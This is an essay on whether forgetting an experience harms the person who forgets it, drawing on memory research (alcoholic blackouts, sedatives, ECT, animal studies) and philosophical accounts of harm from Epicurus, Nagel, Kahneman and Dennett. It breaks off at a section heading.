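# Does losing the memory of an experience harm the person who loses it?

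## What is the difference between losing an experience and losing the memory of it?

People lose memories of their own lives through drink, sedation, brain injury, some medical treatments and the passage of time. The forgotten event still happened and the person was there for it, so whether the loss harms them is a question about well-being as much as about the brain. An *experience* is what it is like for someone to live through an event. A *record* is whatever the mind stores that would let the person recall the experience later. *Recollection* is the act of remembering, which can itself be pleasant or unpleasant.

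A guest enjoys a four-hour party and wakes the next day with no memory of it. A worker spends eight hours completing a task and afterwards remembers nothing of the day. Both were conscious throughout. The worker still has the finished task, but the guest may have nothing left, because people mostly go to parties for the experience and mostly do tasks for the result.

The guest could wake up with no memory of a party for three reasons. The guest may have stayed at home, so there was no party to remember. The guest may have gone and had a good time, but the brain never stored it. Or the brain may have stored the evening and something later removed the record, which is *erasure*. The guest misses the enjoyment itself only by staying at home. In the other two cases, the guest's life still contains four happy hours, although the guest cannot look back on them.

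### Evenings the brain never stores

Psychologists commonly divide memory into stages, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists as encoding (taking in information and putting it into a form the mind can keep), storage and retrieval. Storage includes consolidation, which makes a new record stable. An alcoholic blackout, the closest everyday match to the party guest, is a failure near the start of this sequence. Roughly half of people who drink have blackouts, according to the Brown University School of Public Health's *Study tests whether a simple memory quiz while drinking can spot alcohol blackouts* (2026). Drinkers in this state can talk and make decisions. They do not know they are having a blackout, and usually nobody around them can tell.

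White (2003), in *What Happened?*, explains how a drinker can have an experience without forming a lasting memory of it. Alcohol leaves older memories in place and lets the drinker hold new information briefly, but large amounts stop that information from passing into long-term storage. In one experiment White describes, ten men drank about half a litre of bourbon over roughly four hours while a researcher showed them children's toys and scenes from erotic films. Most of them could recall what they had seen two minutes later. After thirty minutes, and again the next day when sober, half of the men remembered neither the items nor being shown them. Most of the ten met the criteria for alcoholism, so the share who blacked out tells us little about drinkers in general. But their recall after two minutes is good evidence that the men took in what they were shown and that the later memory loss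 came from a failure to store it.

Blackouts can also be complete or fragmentary. After a complete blackout, no amount of prompting brings anything back. Fragmentary blackouts are far more common, and reminders bring back part of the evening. White reports that of fifty students interviewed about their blackouts, four in five eventually recalled bits and pieces. Getting drunk again does not seem to help, despite folklore that it does.

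It is hard to tell that someone is not forming memories while they are still drinking. Brown University School of Public Health describes a study in which 63 young adults looked at an image on their phones while drinking and tried to recall it fifteen minutes later. Of those who passed every test, 99 per cent did not later report a complete blackout. Failing was much less informative, since only about 39 per cent of failed tests preceded a reported blackout, and distraction could explain many of the rest.

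The sedative midazolam limits memory of events after the dose, as *Neuropsychopharmacological effects of midazolam on the human brain* explains, and anaesthetists value it partly for that reason. Its use leaves open whether pain that a sedated patient feels but never remembers still counts against the procedure. Memories can also fail to form without a drug. In transient global amnesia, a sudden and temporary disorder, people stop forming new memories but keep most of their general knowledge, as *Memory and Resting-State Connectivity in Acute Transient Global Amnesia* (2026) confirms.

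### Records that form and then disappear

Losing a record that already exists takes a different kind of interference. Moon, Esfahani-Bayerl and colleagues (2020), in *Propofol Modulates Early Memory Consolidation in Humans*, had patients learn a list of fifteen words before eye surgery. One group received the anaesthetic propofol about 13 minutes after learning the list, and another about 105 minutes after. Once the patients had recovered, the early group recalled a median of 66.7 per cent of the words, compared with 93.3 per cent for the late group and 86.7 per cent for people who had no anaesthetic. All the groups had known the list about equally well beforehand, so the early anaesthetic must have disrupted an existing memory. But when the researchers read the words aloud mixed with others, the early group recognised about as many as the other groups did, so the memory had not been wiped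 out.

These results make it hard to distinguish a memory that never formed from one that formed and was lost. The men in the bourbon experiment had a memory of the toys for two minutes. The surgical patients had one for a quarter of an hour, but it was still fragile. Moon and colleagues estimate that the vulnerable period ends between 21 and 72 minutes after learning. It is reasonable to call the loss erasure if the memory had reached long-term storage and failed encoding if it had not, though some cases will fall in between.

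Electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) is a clear case of memory erasure. Doctors pass a current through the brain of an anaesthetised patient to induce a seizure, usually to treat severe depression, and some patients later find that they have lost memories of their own past. Mathiassen, Semkovska and colleagues (2026), in *Autobiographical memory after electroconvulsive therapy*, pooled nine studies covering 432 patients and 173 controls. ECT patients lost more personal memory than controls by about half a standard deviation. The effect was large when doctors placed electrodes on both sides of the head and small when they treated only the right side. Average scores did not recover in any of the four studies that followed patients for six months or more. Studies with larger effects appeared more likely to be published, so the true loss may be somewhat smaller.

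Jelovac, Landau and colleagues (2025), in *Retrograde amnesia following electroconvulsive therapy for depression*, compared depressed inpatients who had ECT with similar patients who never had it, asking both groups the same questions about their lives at intervals. Patients who had two-sided ECT lost 18 to 21 percentage points more consistent recall than those without ECT, and patients who had right-sided ECT lost 7 to 10 points more. The gap had not closed after three months. But the patients without ECT also lost 24 to 25 per cent, so anyone who holds that losing a record of an experience is always a serious harm has to account for ordinary forgetting too.

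### A memory out of reach may still exist

A memory may still be stored when it cannot be recalled. Ortega-de San Luis and Ryan (2018), in *United states of amnesia*, describe experiments on mice that had learned to fear a chamber where they received a shock. Researchers had altered the mice so that the brain cells active during the shock would later respond to light. A drug given after the training made the mice amnesic, and they no longer froze in the chamber. When the researchers shone light on those cells, the mice froze again. The information had survived, but the mice had been unable to retrieve it. *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* (2026) describes a similar recovery in mice that had forgotten which other mice they had met.

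Simple reminders can sometimes bring back a forgotten memory too. Yang, Zattera and colleagues (2026), in *Creating true and false memories from forgotten information in Drosophila*, trained fruit flies to avoid a smell by pairing it with shocks. A day later the flies no longer avoided the smell, but two or three further exposures to it in the same chamber, without shocks, restored the avoidance. Flies that had never been shocked showed no such change. Altered reminders, however, produced false memories, so a party guest who has forgotten the evening might also form false memories when friends try to fill it in.

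None of this proves that human forgetting works the same way. *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* (2025) argues from human evidence that forgetting comes mainly from decay of the stored record, but acknowledges that researchers disagree. Yang and colleagues also allow that some forgetting may be permanent. Whether a memory is inaccessible or gone matters for harm because a person can in principle regain an inaccessible memory. If the record no longer exists, friends or photographs can supply only information about the event.

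### What the guest and the worker may keep

How much a person loses in "losing the memory" also depends on which kinds of long-term memory are affected. Episodic memory is memory of particular events in one's own life, with a sense of reliving them. Semantic memory holds facts and general knowledge, and procedural memory holds skills such as riding a bicycle.

Brain injuries can separate memory of events from memory of facts. *Memory as Social Glue* describes the patient K.C., who suffered severe brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981. He could no longer re-experience personal events from any period of his life, but he largely kept the facts about himself and the world that he had learned before the accident. Someone with a similar loss who had been to a party might know that it happened and who gave it, but be unable to recall any moment of it.

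The worker's case depends more on skill. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked H.M., a patient whose brain surgery had left him forgetting events soon after they happened, to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although the task seemed new to him each day. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* cautions against reading too much into this, because H.M. was given spoken instructions every time and used them. A worker with no memory of the day might therefore be quicker at the job next time, but only after somebody has explained it again. Sedation may have a similarly uneven effect, since *Midazolam, hippocampal function, and transitive inference* cites substantial evidence that the sedative midazolam impairs conscious memory for facts and events far more than other kinds of learning.

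### Selective edits and rollbacks

A *selective edit* removes the record of one experience but leaves the other changes that experience made to the mind. The closest human example is a study by Marijn Kroes and colleagues in the Netherlands, reported in National Geographic's *Shocking Memories Away* (2013). They showed 39 people with severe depression two illustrated stories, one about a kidnapping and one about a boy hit by a car. A week later they reminded each person of one story, and some of the patients then received electroconvulsive therapy (ECT). On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, those patients scored 25 per cent on the story they had been reminded of, no better than guessing, and 35 per cent on the other. Patients who did not receive ECT got about half of the questions right on the story they had been reminded of.

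The result is striking, but the test was modest. The patients remembered little of the comparison story either, and both stories were slide shows from a laboratory. Later attempts to use the idea on real memories have been disappointing. *Effectiveness of Emotional Memory Reactivation vs Control Memory Reactivation Before Electroconvulsive Therapy* (2020) describes a trial in which patients who recalled personal emotional memories just before ECT recovered from depression no better than a control group. The trial did not measure forgetting, but its investigators suspected that old memories had been too resistant to change. *Erasing "bad memories"* (2025) notes that clinical trials of the approach for post-traumatic stress have not succeeded.

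A *rollback* returns the whole mind to a state saved before the experience. No treatment can do this to a human brain, but it would be possible in principle for an emulated mind, or em, a working computer model of a particular person's brain. No human em exists, and the thought experiments about ems assume that they would be conscious.

Suppose an em goes to the party at eight, and at midnight its operator restores the copy saved at eight. The em loses its memory of the evening, along with its good mood, its tiredness, its new liking for a stranger and the half-learned song. An em restored in the same way after the eight-hour task would lose its practice as well as its memory of the day. If the operator instead deleted only the memory, the em would keep the practice and might be puzzled by how easily the work came. An operator could also give the task to a short-lived copy, which the economist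 Robin Hanson calls a spur, and then end the copy, but that raises further questions about who loses anything. If the operator keeps a file of the em as it was at midnight, the memory of the party is inaccessible to the restored em but has not been destroyed.

### Two meanings of an unchanged later life

People often say that forgetting is harmless when it leaves later life unchanged. "Unchanged" can mean that life goes on as if the event had never happened, or that it goes on as it would have after the event, except that the person no longer remembers it.

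Suppose that at the party the guest makes a friend, promises to help somebody move house, and drinks enough to wake with a headache. If the guest loses only the memory of the party, they still have a new friend, a promise to keep and a headache. If they lose the experience itself, so that life goes on as though there had been no party, they have none of these.

| What happens | Hours of enjoyment | Recollection | Other changes in the guest | Changes in other people |
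|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest stays at home | None | None | None | None |
| Party, remembered | Four | Yes | Remain | Remain |
| Party, no record formed | Four | None | Mostly remain | Remain |
| Party, then selective edit | Four | None | Remain | Remain |
| Party, then rollback | Four | None | Removed | Remain |

A rollback resets only the one guest. The new friend still remembers the conversation and expects help with the move. The operator would have to roll back the other guests as well, or hold the party somewhere cut off from everyone the em will meet again, for the em's later life to match the one it would have had without the party. Four hours would also have passed in the outside world, unless the operator ran the party fast enough for the gap not to matter.

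The two meanings call for different comparisons. The first is with the same party remembered, and the forgotten party lacks whatever remembering it would have added. Compared with an evening at home, the party gave the guest four hours of enjoyment, minus the headache and whatever pleasure the guest would have had at home. The guest can be worse off on the first comparison and better off on the second without contradiction, so a claim that forgetting did or did not harm the guest is incomplete without the alternative it is being compared with.

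How much better or worse off the guest is depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually group the answers into three families. *Hedonism* holds that only pleasure and pain ultimately count, so the party's value to the guest lies in the enjoyment of the evening and any later pleasure in recalling it. *Desire theories* hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, which may include having memories of a party or having a task finished. On many versions, a desire can be satisfied or frustrated without the person finding out. *Objective-list theories* hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The worker's day might then count as an achievement even though the worker has forgotten it, while the guest who cannot remember how a friendship began may lack a small piece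 of self-knowledge that no pleasure makes up for.

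## Can a loss that is never noticed harm the person who suffers it?

Suppose the guest never finds out that a memory is missing. Nobody mentions the party, no photographs turn up, and the guest lives another forty years without ever missing the memory. Many people would say that the loss cannot have harmed the guest, because it caused no pain.

The best-known version of that thought is the argument by the Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) that death does not harm the person who dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, revised July 2026) sets out the argument's two assumptions. The first is that only pleasant and painful experiences are good or bad for us in themselves, and the second is that anything else can be good or bad for us only by causing such experiences. Death causes none, so it cannot be bad for the person who dies. An erasure that nobody notices causes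 none either, so by the same argument it would be harmless.

But an event can also matter because of the experiences it prevents. A sedative before surgery is good for a patient because it spares them pain. The same sedative is bad for someone if it makes them sleep through a joyful occasion, even if they wake up feeling well. Erasing the guest's memory might be bad for them in a similar way, because it prevents the pleasure of thinking back on the evening.

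### The man whose friends betray him

In *Death*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1970) argued against the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. He imagined a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, while people who despise him are polite to his face. The man never finds out. If only felt harms count, he has suffered no misfortune. Nagel replied that people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because betrayal is bad, and that it would be strange to think it is bad only because discovering it makes them unhappy.

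Nagel's argument is persuasive about betrayal, but its implications for memory are less clear. Suppose the guest learns a year later that somebody erased their memory of the evening, and is appalled. By Nagel's reasoning, the guest is reacting to something that was already bad. But the guest may be angry at the person who did it, or anxious about what happened that night, and care very little about the memory itself. People who realise they have simply forgotten an old dinner party usually don't mind much. Nagel therefore gives good reason to think that an unnoticed loss can harm someone, but leaves open whether losing a memory is that kind of loss.

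Nagel's other main example is closer to amnesia. A brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the condition of a contented infant, who doesn't mind his state and has a custodian to meet his every need. Nagel points out that the patient was in much the same condition at three months old, when nobody pitied him. We pity him now because of what he was and what he could have been. The injury is far worse than forgetting a party, since it destroys nearly every adult capacity along with the memories. But if Nagel is right, we need to know what someone's life would otherwise have contained, as well as how they feel now, to tell whether they have been harmed.

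Some philosophers still side with Epicurus. *Death does not harm the one who dies* argues that Nagel's comparison between betrayal and death fails, a comparison the philosophers Fischer and Suits had disputed for three decades. Death is a difficult case largely because it leaves nobody behind to be worse off. The guest who forgets a party is still alive, so anyone who thinks the forgetting is harmless needs a different reason.

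### Wounds and deprivations

In the original version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death, Steven Luper distinguishes wounding harms, which put someone in a bad condition such as pain, from depriving harms, which leave them without something good. One of his examples comes from Robert Nozick. An enemy tells your partner an elaborate lie, and your partner comes to hate you but pretends to love you for the rest of your life. You have lost your partner's love, but you never notice anything wrong.

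Luper also separates destroying a good that someone already has from preventing them from getting or keeping one. Erasing a memory destroys an existing record, while an alcoholic blackout or a dose of midazolam prevents one from forming. Either way, the person misses out on remembering the experience later, yet may feel no injury.

A person who believes that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter can accept all this, because lost pleasure is a loss by a hedonist's own standard, whether or not anybody notices it. The view that unnoticed forgetting never harms anyone therefore requires a narrower claim than hedonism, that only suffering counts as harm. On that view, a sedative that made the guest sleep through the whole party would be harmless too. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind and the Morality of Memory*, Grau applies Luper's distinction to the film's memory-erasing clinic and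 argues that its clients lose the truth about their own lives, a good that hedonism leaves out.

### What the comparison costs and gains

The *comparative account of harm* turns the idea of deprivation into a calculation. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it in terms of possible worlds: an event is harmful overall for someone if they would be better off in the closest possible world where it does not happen. The closest world is the one that differs from ours as little as the absence of the event allows. Writing *lifetime well-being* for how well a whole life goes for the person who lives it, the account becomes:

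**Harm = lifetime well-being without the event − lifetime well-being with the event**

A positive result is a harm and a negative result is a benefit. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists can all use the formula, each with their own account of what counts toward lifetime well-being.

Suppose the evening itself is worth 10 units to the guest and remembering it later is worth 3. The units are arbitrary, and everything else in the guest's life stays the same.

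| Course of events | The evening | Later recollection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest stays at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Party, remembered | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Party, forgotten | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If someone erases the guest's memory after the party, the guest ends up with 10 instead of 13, so the erasure is a harm of 3. If we evaluate the party and the erasure together, the alternative is an evening at home, which is worth 0. The harm is then 0 − 10 = −10, which is a benefit of 10.

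Much of the disagreement about forgetting depends on which of these comparisons people make. A friend who tells the guest "you had a great night, so what does it matter?" is thinking of the 10 gained, while a guest who feels cheated is thinking of the 3 lost. Learning more about the evening would not resolve their disagreement.

The result also depends on whether we assess the agreement to lose a memory or the loss itself. Imagine a host who admits only guests who agree in advance to have their memory of the evening deleted. Without the agreement the guest would have stayed at home, so agreeing benefits them by 10. But by midnight the party has already happened. If the host forgot to press the button, the guest would keep the memory and end up with 13, so pressing it harms the guest by 3.

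In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme suggests a way to choose between comparisons. Situations raise questions about what would be good for someone, and only some alternatives are directly relevant to each question. The relevant alternative is staying at home if the guest is deciding whether to accept the invitation, and leaving the record alone if an operator is deciding at midnight whether to delete it. Thieme thinks the comparative account goes wrong because it judges every act by the same test.

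Choosing which outcomes to compare does not determine how much each is worth. If the guest had made a fool of themselves, remembering the evening might be worth −3, and erasing the memory would raise the total from 7 to 10. Someone who thinks knowing one's own past is valuable in itself might put the harm of erasure well above 3, while someone who thinks an evening no longer matters once it is over might put it near zero.

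### When the memory would have gone anyway

Suppose that at midnight an operator deletes an em's memory of the party. Unknown to anyone, a faulty disk would have destroyed the same memory one second later. Without the deletion the em would still have had only 10, so according to the formula the deletion did no harm. The fault did no harm either, because the memory was already gone, yet the em has lost 3 units of recollection.

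Philosophers call this the problem of preemption, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. It is one of the main reasons Ben Bradley gave up the comparative account, which he once defended. De Villiers-Botha (2017) reports in *Harm* that Bradley still thinks it the most plausible account, but fatally flawed. He has suggested that moral philosophers would do better to stop relying on the idea of harm altogether. Neil Feit, who defends the account, replies that events can harm someone together even when none of them does so alone. With neither the deletion nor the faulty disk, the em would have 13, so together they leave it 3 worse off.

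Feit's answer gets the total loss right but does not attribute it to the operator, who pressed the button. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, argues that killing an innocent person harms them even if somebody else would have killed them immediately afterwards. Similarly, an operator could hardly excuse a deletion by pointing out that the disk was about to fail.

Ordinary forgetting raises a milder version of the problem, because most memories fade on their own. Suppose the guest would have enjoyed one unit of recollection a year for three years and then forgotten the party. Erasing the memory the next morning deprives the guest of 3 units, erasing it after two years deprives them of 1, and erasing it after three years deprives them of none. These results seem reasonable. The formula gives implausible answers mainly when the other cause would have acted almost at once rather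 than years later.

### Harming someone and failing to help them

In the version of Bradley's other objection discussed in *Doing Harm* (2023), Batman means to give Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with them, so the comparative account implies that Batman harmed him by keeping them. But most people would say Batman merely failed to do him a favour.

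A similar case involves memory. A friend films the party, intending to give the film to a guest who has blacked out, but then keeps it. If watching it would have given the guest 2 units of pleasure, the formula counts keeping the film as a harm of 2, even though the friend took nothing from the guest. The formula also counts deleting an em's memory after the party as exactly as harmful as switching off memory storage before it starts, because either act leaves the em with 10 units when it could have had 13. Some people will feel that deletion is worse because it takes away something the em already had. If they are right, the difference must come from something other than the em's total well-being, such as a right to keep what is already in one's own mind.

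Too many things also seem to count as harms on this account. Luper observes that his life would be better if he were a genius, but not being one hardly harms him. Similarly, an operator could perhaps give an em perfect recall of every party, worth 20 units each time, but it seems wrong to say that leaving its memory alone harms the em after every party. Nagel thought we might have to limit how remote a possibility can be for missing it to count as a misfortune. He also considered whether limits that are normal for a species are misfortunes at all, since blindness is not one for a mole.

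The fact that everyone forgets most of their evenings doesn't show that forgetting a party is harmless. Nagel argued that if all human beings died after six months of agony, the agony would be no less bad for being universal. Similarly, everyone may lose something by forgetting and simply be used to it. An appeal to what is normal for human beings would also settle little about ems, because their operators could choose how much the ems remember.

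The comparative account still has defenders, including Hanna, who answers the objections from preemption and failing to benefit. De Villiers-Botha argues that both problems arise because the account takes no position on what well-being consists of. That diagnosis fits the forgotten party well, because it is hard to say whether the 3 missing units are a harm or only a missed benefit until we know what made them valuable.

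### When does the guest lose out?

Critics of the comparative account also ask when a deprivation makes someone worse off, which is hard to answer for death. Harm before death would seem to come before its cause, and after death nobody is there to be worse off. Feit and Bradley have both held that death is bad for people after they die, during the time when they would have been enjoying life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it makes no sense to ask how well a dead person is doing at a given time. Others say that death makes a life worse as a whole without making the person worse off at any particular moment.

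This problem mostly does not apply to forgetting, as Grau points out about memory removal. The guest is alive next spring, when their friends are laughing about the party, and has less fun than if they remembered it. The erasure makes the guest worse off on such occasions, just as a sedative makes someone worse off during a celebration they sleep through. The guest may be no worse off on the day of the erasure. If they die the next morning, before any occasion for looking back, they miss no recollections and lose no pleasure.

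Luper separates two questions that people often confuse, which are when an event is bad for someone and when it is true that the event was bad for them. If you stub your toe, that is bad for you only while it hurts, but it is always true that stubbing it was bad for you. Likewise, it can always be true that the erasure made the guest's life worse, even though the guest is worse off only on a handful of evenings.

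Someone who thinks that desires or knowledge matter in their own right will find it harder to say when the harm occurs. If the guest wanted to remember the party, the erasure may have frustrated that desire when the erasure occurred, or for as long as the guest would have gone on wanting to remember. A loss of self-knowledge would presumably last until somebody told the guest what happened. These answers are less tidy than the hedonist's, but they all place the harm within the guest's lifetime.

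### Is a gap in memory a bad state?

The main rival to the comparative account holds that to harm someone is to put them in a bad state, whatever would have happened otherwise. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* treats these as the two most prominent accounts of harm. Elizabeth Harman, a leading supporter of the rival view, argues in *Harming as Causing Harm* that causing someone pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death is enough to harm them.

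A single missing evening is hard to count as an item on that list, because it does not hurt and nobody would call it a disease. But severe amnesia can be a disability, as it plainly was for the patient K.C., who could not relive any event from his own life. On Harman's account, forgetting starts to count as harm somewhere between one missing evening and K.C.'s condition, though it may be impossible to say exactly where. An operator who erased one evening a week would eventually harm an em, even if no single erasure was harmful on its own.

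But Harman claims only that her list is sufficient for harm, which leaves room for other kinds of harm. Shiffrin, who also rejects comparative accounts, thinks the focus on health is too narrow, since many harms don't affect a person's health. She looks for a better explanation in the connection between harm and people's right to run their own lives. On that view, it might matter whether the guest chose the erasure or had it forced on them, so of two people with identical gaps in memory, one could be harmed and the other not.

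Shiffrin mainly objects that comparative accounts put harms and lost benefits on the same scale. Morally, preventing or relieving harm seems to matter more than providing an equal or even larger benefit. If so, it matters what kind of loss the guest's 3 units were, because causing three units of missed nostalgia would be easier to justify than causing three units of pain. Shiffrin allows that someone may identify so strongly with a benefit they already have that losing it becomes a harm. Few people identify that strongly with a party, but many might with their wedding day or the birth of a child.

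She also mentions a billionaire who loses money. The billionaire is worse off, but it is odd to call this a harm in any serious sense, whereas a broken leg harms a billionaire as much as anyone. A person with thousands of good memories who loses one evening seems to me more like the billionaire who loses money than the one who breaks a leg.

Neither approach is generally accepted. Gardner (2014) judges the non-comparative account inadequate, and Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, combines the two, so that someone is harmed if they are either worse off or badly off. On Unruh's view, the forgetful guest has suffered a small harm, because they are worse off than if they remembered. On a purely state-based view like the one behind Harman's list, the guest has probably suffered none. Supporters of either view could agree that the guest has lost something, and that the loss matters much less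 than an injury.

### More than missed pleasure

Hofweber (2026) makes a different complaint about deprivation in *Ignorance and the Harm of Death*, a draft for the Aristotelian Society in London. He accepts that death deprives people of good things but thinks this explains very little, because any harm fits the same pattern. Even a twisted ankle is bad because of what it caused and prevented overall. He especially doubts that the harm of death comes down to missed pleasures, such as the pizza he would have eaten next week. He argues that a large part of the harm is ignorance, since people who die never find out what becomes of their children or anyone else they care about.

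The complaint applies fairly well to forgetting too. Three units of missed reminiscence are a lot like missed pizzas, and they seem to leave out what usually troubles people who wake after a blackout, which is not knowing what they did. We can accept Hofweber's view and keep the formula, since knowledge can also count towards lifetime well-being, but his view suggests that 3 may be the wrong number.

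Hofweber's view applies less obviously to a loss nobody notices. He separates mere ignorance, such as not knowing how many leaves are on the ginkgo tree outside his office, from ignorance about a question that someone is invested in. Only the second is a serious harm. A guest who has no idea there was a party is not wondering about it. But Hofweber also says that if a drug stopped the parents of a missing child from wanting to know what had happened, it would not remove the true source of their suffering. An unnoticed erasure is somewhat like that drug, because it takes away the guest's curiosity along with the memory. If the parents would still lack something important, perhaps the guest does too.

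I think the answer depends on what happened during the missing hours. Hofweber holds that people need to know their story so far to continue it, but they could forget most parties without affecting the rest of the story. If the guest had made a promise that night, or badly hurt a friend, the gap would leave the guest mistaken about something they care about, even if they never thought to ask. The same goes for the worker who is missing eight hours, who might have been proud of the task or refused to do it again.

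## Does an experience keep its value once it is forgotten?

The earlier sums valued a forgotten party at 10 units, as if losing the memory took nothing away from the evening itself. Many people would dispute that figure because they feel that a pleasure nobody can look back on is wasted, and that a pain nobody remembers hardly matters. If they are right, the forgotten party might be worth only 2 units, or none.

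The argument for counting the full 10 units is that the guest enjoyed the party on Saturday, which was good for the guest at the time, and nothing that happens on Sunday can change how it felt. As far as pleasure and pain are concerned, how well a life goes depends on all the pleasure and pain in it, whenever they occur. The total therefore still includes the party's 10 units, and erasing the memory can remove only the pleasure of looking back.

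The same applies to pain. If the pain of an operation is worth −50 to a patient during surgery, it is still worth −50 after the patient forgets it, although the patient avoids any further suffering the memory would have caused.

The weak point in this argument is the step from "forgetting can't change what happened" to "forgetting can't change what it was worth". Later events do seem to change the worth of some things people have done. Three months of training seem less worthwhile if the organisers cancel the race, and so do the worker's eight hours if somebody deletes the finished file. A critic could say that forgetting makes the party pointless in the same way.

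But people train and work largely for the sake of something later, so their efforts can fail. They don't usually enjoy a party in order to remember it. If they did, it would be hard to explain why remembering was worth anything, since recollection is also an experience they will eventually forget. And if pleasures count only for as long as we remember them, none of a person's pleasures count once that person is dead. The critic could require only that the memory last a while, but would then have to say how long, and whether the two minutes for which the men in the bourbon experiment remembered the toys would be enough.

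If only remembered moments have value, almost all of an ordinary contented life has none. Kahneman and Riis suggest that a person lives through about 20,000 moments in a waking day and more than 500 million in seventy years, and that nearly all of them are forgotten.

### A pain "worth nothing"

A reader of the website AskPhilosophers asked a 78-year-old woman whether her parents had been wrong to have her ears pierced when she was about one. The question surprised her. She said that she had always wanted to wear earrings and that the piercing would have been much worse at seven or twelve. She also said the pain was "worth nothing" because she couldn't remember it.

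The philosopher Stairs (2018), replying on the site, agreed with her. He had had several colonoscopies and thought he might well have felt pain under midazolam and forgotten it. If so, he said, the pain did not matter, and he would take the same drug again. Stairs thinks that how a pain fits into the rest of a life matters much more than the pain itself. A remembered pain, for example, can intrude on someone's thoughts or leave them with a phobia.

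Everybody can accept part of the woman's remark. Piercing a seven-year-old's ears adds fear beforehand and an unpleasant memory afterwards, so lifetime well-being would be lower. But her remark goes further. If her parents could have numbed her ears safely and at no cost, they would surely have had a reason to do it, and that reason could not depend on what she would remember at 78.

In Philosophy Now's *Iatrogenic Torture*, a philosopher who is offered a sedative of this kind decides to refuse it, because patients still feel the pain they later forget. The philosopher also thinks doctors should let patients judge the matter for themselves. Stairs and this philosopher disagree about whether pain matters if it leaves no memory, though they may agree about what the drug does.

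Medical practice falls somewhere between them. *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics* (Salis and Brenna, 2022) discusses conscious sedation, which doctors use for procedures such as setting a broken bone. Patients are drowsy but can often wince or cry out, and soon afterwards they cannot recall the procedure. Salis and Brenna know of no setting where doctors rely on amnesia without any pain relief. One reason is that untreated pain raises blood pressure and stress hormones, and it can slow healing or lead to chronic pain even if the patient has forgotten it.

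We can't tell from those physical effects whether a forgotten pain is bad in itself. Salis and Brenna define harm as a lasting fall in well-being below an acceptable level, so on their definition a brief, forgotten pain could hardly be a harm. Yet they also say that doctors have an ethical reason to reduce pain that no longer threatens the body, and they treat this as separate from preventing the memory of it. They seem to accept that pain matters while it lasts, even if it doesn't count as a harm.

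### Kahneman's holiday and operation

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman offered two thought experiments that seem to support the woman with the pierced ears. In a talk, Kahneman (2015) distinguished two points of view within one person: the *experiencing self*, which lives through each moment, and the *remembering self*, which looks back and tells the story. A person answers "does it hurt now?" as the experiencing self and "how was your trip?" as the remembering self.

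Kahneman asked his audience to imagine that at the end of their next holiday, all their pictures would be destroyed and they would take a drug that erased their memory of it. He then asked whether they would still choose the same holiday. *The Unreliable Narrator*, an essay on Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, quotes a version that includes the question of how much people would pay for such a trip. Most people would turn down the trip, according to Shortform's *Remembering Self*, a summary of the book.

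In the companion case, a patient stays awake through a painful operation, screams and begs the surgeon to stop, then takes a drug that erases all memory of it. Kahneman's informal impression was that most people were remarkably indifferent to this prospect. He said he pitied his own suffering self, but no more than he would pity a stranger in pain.

The holiday case shows that people value memories, but not that they value only memories. Someone who would pay £1,000 for an ordinary holiday and £600 for a forgotten one puts most of the value in the holiday itself. A person who refuses to go may dislike the long flight or the idea of taking an amnesia drug. Some people also travel to learn about a place, and the drug would largely defeat that purpose. A free and effortless afternoon on a beach, forgotten by evening, would be a better test.

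Kahneman's reaction to the operation shows how little he identified with the person on the operating table. It doesn't support "worth nothing" either, because a stranger's pain is still bad for the stranger, and a decent surgeon would try to prevent it. Shortform reports a similar split, in which people choose the shorter of two painful episodes for somebody else but go by their memories when they choose for themselves. If forgotten agony were worth nothing, it would be worth nothing in other people too. Yet if people learned that their sister had spent yesterday screaming through an operation, few would feel that nothing bad had happened, even if she didn't remember it.

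### An anaesthetic made of paralysis and amnesia

The philosopher Dennett (1978), in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, devised a harsher version of Kahneman's operation, starting from a real medical mistake. The poison curare paralyses the muscles without dulling sensation, but in the 1940s some doctors took it for a general anaesthetic and used it for major surgery. Their patients lay still. When the drug wore off, they complained that they had felt every stroke of the scalpel. The doctors did not believe them, perhaps because most of the patients were infants and small children. Eventually a doctor underwent a test under curare and confirmed what the patients had said.

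Dennett then imagined adding an amnestic, a drug that causes amnesia. It would have no effect on experience or memory for some hours, then wipe out all memory of those hours. Patients would feel the whole operation but be unable to say so, and afterwards they would remember nothing to complain about. This report calls this erasure because a patient would still remember the first incision while feeling the tenth.

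Dennett thought most people would find this an unacceptable substitute for an anaesthetic, even if it were cheaper and safer. He had met a few who said they would accept it, and suspected they were influenced by behaviourism, roughly the view that pain is nothing more than the behaviour that goes with it.

Dennett's case is good evidence that forgotten pain remains bad. The patient has no bad memories or complaints afterwards, so if the drug is a bad anaesthetic, it must be because of the pain during the operation. But people who imagine taking the drug usually imagine a future operation. Their horror may be partly dread, and they might care much less if they learned that a surgeon had used it on them last year.

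Dennett also asked how we know that ordinary anaesthetics don't work like this. Anaesthetists routinely use paralysing drugs, and some of their other drugs impair memory, so a patient who lies still and later remembers nothing may have been in pain. One anaesthetist told him that when they suspected a patient had been awake, they sometimes gave scopolamine, a drug that causes amnesia, "to get us off the hook".

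He answered that general anaesthetics suppress the brain's arousal system. Signals from the wound still reach the cortex, the brain's outer layer, but they fade there without having their usual wider effects. This gives doctors a reason to think that the drugs prevent pain as well as memories of pain, though it does not guarantee that every patient has been given enough of them.

### What a squeezed hand can show

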